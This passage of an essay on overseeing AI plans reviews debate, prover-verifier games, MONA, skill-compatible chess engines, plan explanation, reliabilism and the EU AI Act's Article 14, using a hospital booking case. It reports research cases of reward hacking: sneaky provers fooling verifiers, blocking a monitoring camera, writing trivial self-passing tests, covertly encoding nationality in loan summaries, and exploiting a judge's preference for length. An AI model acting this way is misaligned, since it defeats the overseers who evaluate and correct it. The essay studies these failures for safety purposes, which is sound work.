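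Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school maths problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier, sometimes with correct solutions (the "helpful" role) and sometimes with wrong ones (the "sneaky" role). Then they retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

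As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model took part in it. They also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones. People found it hard to evaluate solutions from a model trained only to be right. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than that model, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

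Debate among models has a mixed record. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most of the positive results come from tests that withhold material from the judge, such as a story that only the debaters have read. Debate may help in those tests mainly by giving the judge missing facts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles and let the judge see everything. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

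The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, the judge checked much less itself once it had a critic, and took the criticism on trust. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a human judge could easily make the same mistake.

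Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained with the real answers.

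The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but left less room for careful explanation.

### Experiments with human judges

People seem to gain more from debate than weak models do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

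*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, including the history of supersonic airliners, and about half the participants started with a false belief. After a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

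When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In most settings, debate produced no gain for model judges comparable to the gain for human judges.

The human result is encouraging for debate, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Combining several people's votes and giving confident voters more weight raised accuracy to 65.3%. An overseer would need much higher accuracy to approve anything important based on a debate alone.

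### What a judge can do after accepting an answer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes its aim as verifiability without transparency. A person accepts a model's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most one half for every check, regardless of the earlier results, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten checks. Passing is therefore a sound reason to accept the claim, but as with Ben's check of Ann's map colouring, the person may learn nothing from the checks about how to use the result.

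Debate can leave a judge in the same position. The person who looked up the library version knows which debater was right, and that may be all she needs to reject the change. If the company later switches to another library, she won't know which parts of the program depend on the old one. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility, which lets someone verify a solution, from an account of how the model reasoned, and note that a model can provide either without the other.

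One test by Carro and colleagues comes a little closer to navigating. Some participants read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question before the debate, but the result wasn't significantly better than chance. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that a corrected belief, such as that supersonic airliners once carried passengers, helps with related questions. None of the experiments asked judges to adapt a plan after a change.

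Small checks could help with navigation if the pieces were also subgoals. Splitting the proof about n² + 3n into even and odd cases gives a reader two claims to check and shows her how the proof works. Repeatedly halving a million-step calculation makes an error easy to locate, but step 524,288 probably doesn't complete anything in particular. Debate and process supervision reward models for claims that withstand checking, and a model can divide its work into such claims without making its plan any clearer.

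After asking the 120 questions, the clinic manager has good reason to believe that every clinic has a doctor. If Dr Osei falls ill on Thursday, the manager can ask them again about any new rota the agent proposes. But to draw up the new rota herself, she would need to know why the agent put him at Harbour and which other doctors it could have sent.

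## What should oversight require when no person could have produced the plan?

Suppose a hospital wants to merge the booking systems at its two sites, and an AI agent proposes to do it in 200 steps over six weeks. The agent will move appointments, change staff rotas to match, and finally shut down the older system and delete its records. Nobody at the hospital could have produced this plan, which fits thousands of patients around several hundred staff, but somebody still has to decide whether to let the agent start.

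The plan contains a mistake. Some patients need a blood test before a scan, to show that their kidneys can cope with the dye. They used to have the test on a Monday and the scan on a Thursday. The plan moves 60 of these scans to Mondays and the tests to the Friday before, so the gap is still three days. But the laboratory takes two working days to return results and closes at weekends, so the results will arrive on Tuesday, a day after the scan.

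A debate between two AI systems might expose this if one of them knew the laboratory's hours. Instead of more checking, the hospital could insist on an agent that takes only steps whose use an overseer can foresee, or one whose work the staff could take over at any time. It could also demand an explanation of the whole plan, or judge the agent by its results.

### Rewarding steps whose use an overseer can foresee

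In reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn a multi-step trick in which each step looks harmless. An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for such tricks without anyone having to spot them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". When an agent takes action a in situation s, ordinary training aims for the highest value of

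r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA aims for the highest value of

r<sub>I</sub>(s, a) + r<sub>A</sub>(s, a)

Here r<sub>I</sub> is the immediate reward, and r<sub>A</sub> is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but training rewards only the preparations that the overseer expects to be useful.

In one experiment, an agent on a small grid has to push a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and collect two points instead of one. Ordinary training rewards blocking the camera because it leads to the extra point. Under MONA, blocking earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use for it adds none. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that the agent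 cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. After MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write ten tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. When the task was to sort a list, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed every test. The MONA version wrote a program that sorted the list, and across all the tasks the MONA version earned less reward than the other model but did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

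In the third experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With one point for a right decision and minus one for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

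The model with ordinary training beat this score by hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent, the summary made her finances sound healthy. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned about her "extremely low margin". The MONA version scored about 0.4 and didn't use nationality.

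*MONA Three Month Later*, a follow-up post, reports that in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect that earlier safety training had taught the model to avoid the subject. If so, a model may conceal the reason for a decision even when nobody penalises it for being open.

### What the overseer has to be able to do

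MONA requires different things of an overseer depending on how she makes her forecasts. In the strictest version, she imagines finishing the job herself and approves a step if it would help her do so. This requires her to be able to produce the rest of the plan. In a looser version, she assumes the agent will carry on and judges how useful the step will be to it. She then has to understand why the step helps, which is closer to navigating. Farquhar and colleagues expect the looser version to be right in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than producing one.

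The overseer must not base her approval on what actually happens next. In the loan experiment, when the researchers set the approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result, the hidden nationality came back. Asking a very accurate forecaster, such as a prediction market, carries a similar risk, because it may correctly predict a high reward without revealing that the reward will come from a trick.

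MONA seems to have almost no downside in the experiments, because it gave up only reward that nobody wanted the agent to earn. The downside appears when a surprising plan is good. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because people couldn't foresee its use. They don't recommend the method for current systems. But a MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. They prove that if r<sub>A</sub> is the total reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

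Real overseers forecast less accurately than the ones in that proof. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera game with a program that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe.

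MONA wouldn't protect the hospital from its mistake. The agent has nothing to gain from scanning patients before their results arrive, so better incentives wouldn't prevent the mistake. An overseer who knows that the scanners are idle on Mondays might well forecast that moving scans to that day will help. To catch the mistake, she would have to think of the laboratory's weekend closure herself, as the clinic manager had to think of the empty Friday afternoon.

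### Leaving work that others can continue

A chess engine's strong move may be useless to a club player who has to play the next one. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built engines that take this into account. They define a powerful system's action as interpretable if and only if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. This tests one part of navigating a strategy, and a system can pass without explaining its actions.

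The weaker player in most of their experiments was a version of Maia, a program that imitates human players, that plays at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. They paired it with a stronger engine in two team formats. In the tag team, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult. In "hand and brain", the stronger engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses a move for that type of piece.

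The researchers designed three partners for Maia. Tree looks ahead by assuming that everyone plays like Maia. Expector has models of the other players and, in the tag team, chooses the move with the best average result over the possible coin tosses for the next two turns. Attuned is a version of Leela, the superhuman engine, with further training on games between mixed teams. Each pair played against a team of Leela and an identical Maia. Draws count as half a win:

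| Maia's partner | Score in the tag team | Score in hand and brain | Partner's score alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% |

(The paper gives two slightly different figures for some hand-and-brain results. The last column is for the tag-team versions.)

All three lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess, but their teams beat Leela's. In the tag team, Expector's moves reduced its side's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Maia's moves reduced that chance by 3.37 points when Expector was its partner and 4.21 when Leela was. The improvement in Maia's moves was four times as large as the difference between Expector's and Leela's.

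Some of this advantage came from setting traps for the other team's Maia, and a hospital has no equivalent of that opponent. Hamade and colleagues tested a version of Expector that looked only for ways to help its partner, which scored 57%, and a version that only set traps, which scored 62.5%. The 57% is the better guide to how much this design could help an overseer.

The engines also relied on information about their partner. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened version of Stockfish, a more conventional chess program, Expector and Attuned each scored 44%. Expector did better with models of 23 real Lichess players, scoring a median of 53.3% while using a generic Maia to predict their moves. The study did not test the engines with human partners.

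For the hospital, compatible work might mean merging one department at a time, so that staff could run the bookings by hand if the agent stopped. This would probably take longer than six weeks. It would help greatly in an emergency, but staff who took over smoothly could also keep scheduling blood tests on Fridays, because this design requires them to be able to continue the work but not to know whether it was right.

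### Asking why the plan isn't different

The hospital could instead require an explanation of the plan itself. This would list the subgoals, such as "use the scanners that stand idle on Mondays", and the alternatives the agent rejected. It would also include conditions for stopping, such as "don't delete the old records until every future appointment appears in the new system". Summaries of an agent's landmarks would supply the subgoals, but not necessarily the rejected alternatives or the stopping conditions.

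A manager will also want to ask why the plan does one thing instead of another. Researchers in explainable planning, which studies how to explain the plans that software produces, call these contrastive questions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a way to answer them. Suppose the manager asks, "Why not leave the scans on Thursdays?" The planner adds a rule that the 60 scans must stay on Thursdays, makes the best plan it can under that rule, and shows her both plans. She might learn that patients would then wait 31 days on average instead of 24. She can add more rules and ask again, and sometimes her rules will lead to a better plan.

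In a comparative study, this approach helped people understand plans better. But the system only highlighted the differences, and people wanted a deeper explanation of them. The manager would have the same complaint, since she'd know that Thursdays add seven days but not why.

Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the person lacks a fact. The taxi driver's map might show 20 minutes through the tunnel and 26 over the north bridge, so his dispatcher's route over the bridge looks six minutes too long. Once he hears that the tunnel is flooded, the bridge is the best route on his map too. Researchers call this kind of explanation model reconciliation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the machine's best plan the best one in that model as well. The planner has to search for a suitable update, since the dispatcher may know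 many things about the city that the driver doesn't, and only the flood matters here.

*Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) describes the aim as a plan that the person's model could generate. A plan can follow from her model, and so meet this aim, even if she could never work it out herself, just as a tablebase's best moves follow from the rules of chess. Reconciliation would give no new information to a player who knows the rules. It helps when a plan depends on a fact the person lacks, but much less when it depends on a long search.

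People seem to find such explanations convincing. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) reports a study in which the explanations helped people recognise that a robot's plans were correct and optimal. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. That was good because the plans were sound, but the hospital's plan is not. In the study of everyday tasks by Gaole He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans about as often as good ones.

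The method also assumes that the machine's model is right. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes that explaining a plan may reveal that the model is wrong. This would be the hospital's best chance to find the mistake before the plan starts. If the agent lists "blood results take two days" among its reasons, a manager may miss the error, while anyone from the laboratory would object at once. So the hospital should choose carefully who reads the explanation. It should also check that the agent behaves as the explanation predicts.

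### Relying on results

Process reliabilism is the view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, most people who use a calculator have never asked how it finds a square root. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this view to computer simulations that nobody can follow in full. They call their version computational reliabilism and discuss four sources of it.

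The first is verification and validation, checking that the program calculates correctly and that its results match the world. The others are robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. The hospital could run the plan on a copy of last year's bookings, then see whether it still works if twice as many patients miss their appointments. It could also check how the agent's earlier reorganisations turned out and ask senior staff whether the new waiting times are plausible.

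Critics of reliabilism, such as the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998), object that the same result comes from many processes at once, and these may differ in reliability. Suppose the agent has moved 10,000 appointments without an error and reorganised three hospitals, one of them badly. It has no record for hospitals whose laboratories close at weekends. The manager can't tell from the theory which of these records to use.

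Another objection comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a man with a reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. BonJour thought the man's beliefs weren't justified, however often they were true. Computational reliabilism has a good answer, because its four sources are evidence of reliability that a user can examine.

But the evidence may be hard to get. To be 95% confident that an agent's plans fail less than 1% of the time, the hospital would need to see about 299 succeed in a row, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of such a run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing a flexible agent beforehand can't cover every sequence of actions it might take, because nobody can list them all. It also argues that reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch errors, and that people need to assess an agent's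 actions while it works.

### Do reliable results suffice?

Some people conclude that no consequential plan should go ahead unless an overseer can navigate it. Others reply that this would rule out much of medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued along these lines in 2019. Because aspirin worked, doctors were right to give it to patients for some 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain.

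The example is good, but it supports something narrower than relying on results alone. Medicine shows that people can often manage without understanding the mechanism, but it gives much less support to managing without understanding the plan. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works. They know what it's for, which signs of poisoning to look for, when to stop it and what to try next. They test patients' blood regularly, because a harmful dose isn't much higher than a useful one. They lack a full step explanation of what the drug does in the body, but they can navigate the treatment. The driver was in the reverse position after her thirty turns.

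How much the plan matters depends partly on whether the hospital can undo a mistake. If the first few Monday scans fail, it can change the following week's bookings without anyone having understood the plan in advance. Requiring that understanding could do more harm than the mistake. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that oversight can undermine an agent's main attraction, its ability to work on its own.

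Ten thousand successful appointment moves are no evidence that deleting the old records is safe, and discovering a mistake afterward won't bring the records back. Before deleting them, the hospital needs someone who can explain what the deletion is for, what has to be finished first and what would be a reason to wait. Or it could keep a copy of the records for a year, which would probably cost less than training such a person.

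The case for requiring an overseer who can navigate the plan is strongest when an action is irreversible and also has no close precedents. Death under general anaesthetic is irreversible, and doctors still don't fully understand how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. But patients can reasonably accept the risk because there have been so many similar operations and the failures are easy to see.

Reversible actions can also become irreversible over time. The hospital can restore a cancelled scan only until its original date passes, and if the scan would have found a tumour, the delay could matter a great deal. By step 150, reversing step 30 may also mean reversing dozens of later steps that depend on it. A "reversible" label should therefore include a deadline and a list of the other steps that would also have to be reversed.

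### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14, as legislators adopted it in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they're in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
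- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Understanding capacities and limitations is global knowledge of the system, which needn't tell a manager why the agent moved the scans.

The duty about interpreting output is more relevant to the plan. For a credit score, it presumably means knowing what the number does and doesn't indicate. For a 200-step plan, one could argue that it requires knowing what the parts are for. But the article doesn't mention subgoals or rejected alternatives, and a provider could argue just as easily that an accurate description of each step is enough.

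The stop button may be the most demanding item, because a half-finished reorganisation may be worse than none. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a system can return to a safe state only if someone has defined one, and that returning may be impossible after irreversible actions. But the provider could mark safe stopping points in advance, and the overseer would then only need to stop at one of them. So the article covers the plan at most indirectly, and it doesn't clearly require an overseer who can adapt the plan.

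The duty also doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, but an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

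The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write compliance standards for the Act. These could specify what interpreting a long plan involves. Even then, the duty might not cover this hospital's agent, because the Act lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk but not ordinary appointment booking.

### Two hundred steps

The hospital doesn't have to choose a single design. For its reorganisation, they would work roughly like this:

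| Design | What the hospital would demand | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable steps | An agent that learned from staff forecasts of how useful each step would be | The laboratory's weekend closure, if no forecaster thinks of it |
| Work that others can continue | Bookings that staff could run by hand if the agent stopped | Mistakes that staff carry on after taking over |
| Explanation of the plan | Subgoals, rejected alternatives, stopping conditions and answers to "why not?" | False assumptions that no reader recognises |
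| Reliable results | Tests on a copy, a trial in one department and a record of earlier projects | Harm that no test measures or that appears after the trial |

The test on a copy of last year's bookings probably wouldn't reveal the problem with the blood tests, because the copy would use the agent's own figure of two days for the laboratory. A trial in one department would reveal it on the first Monday, when the radiographer would find no results and send a few patients home after a wasted journey.

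The manager would then have to change the plan. If she knew only that the Monday scans had failed, she would probably try to move them back to Thursdays, when the agent had already booked patients from the other site. If she also knew that the scans had been moved to use the idle scanners, she could leave them on Mondays and move the blood tests to Wednesdays.
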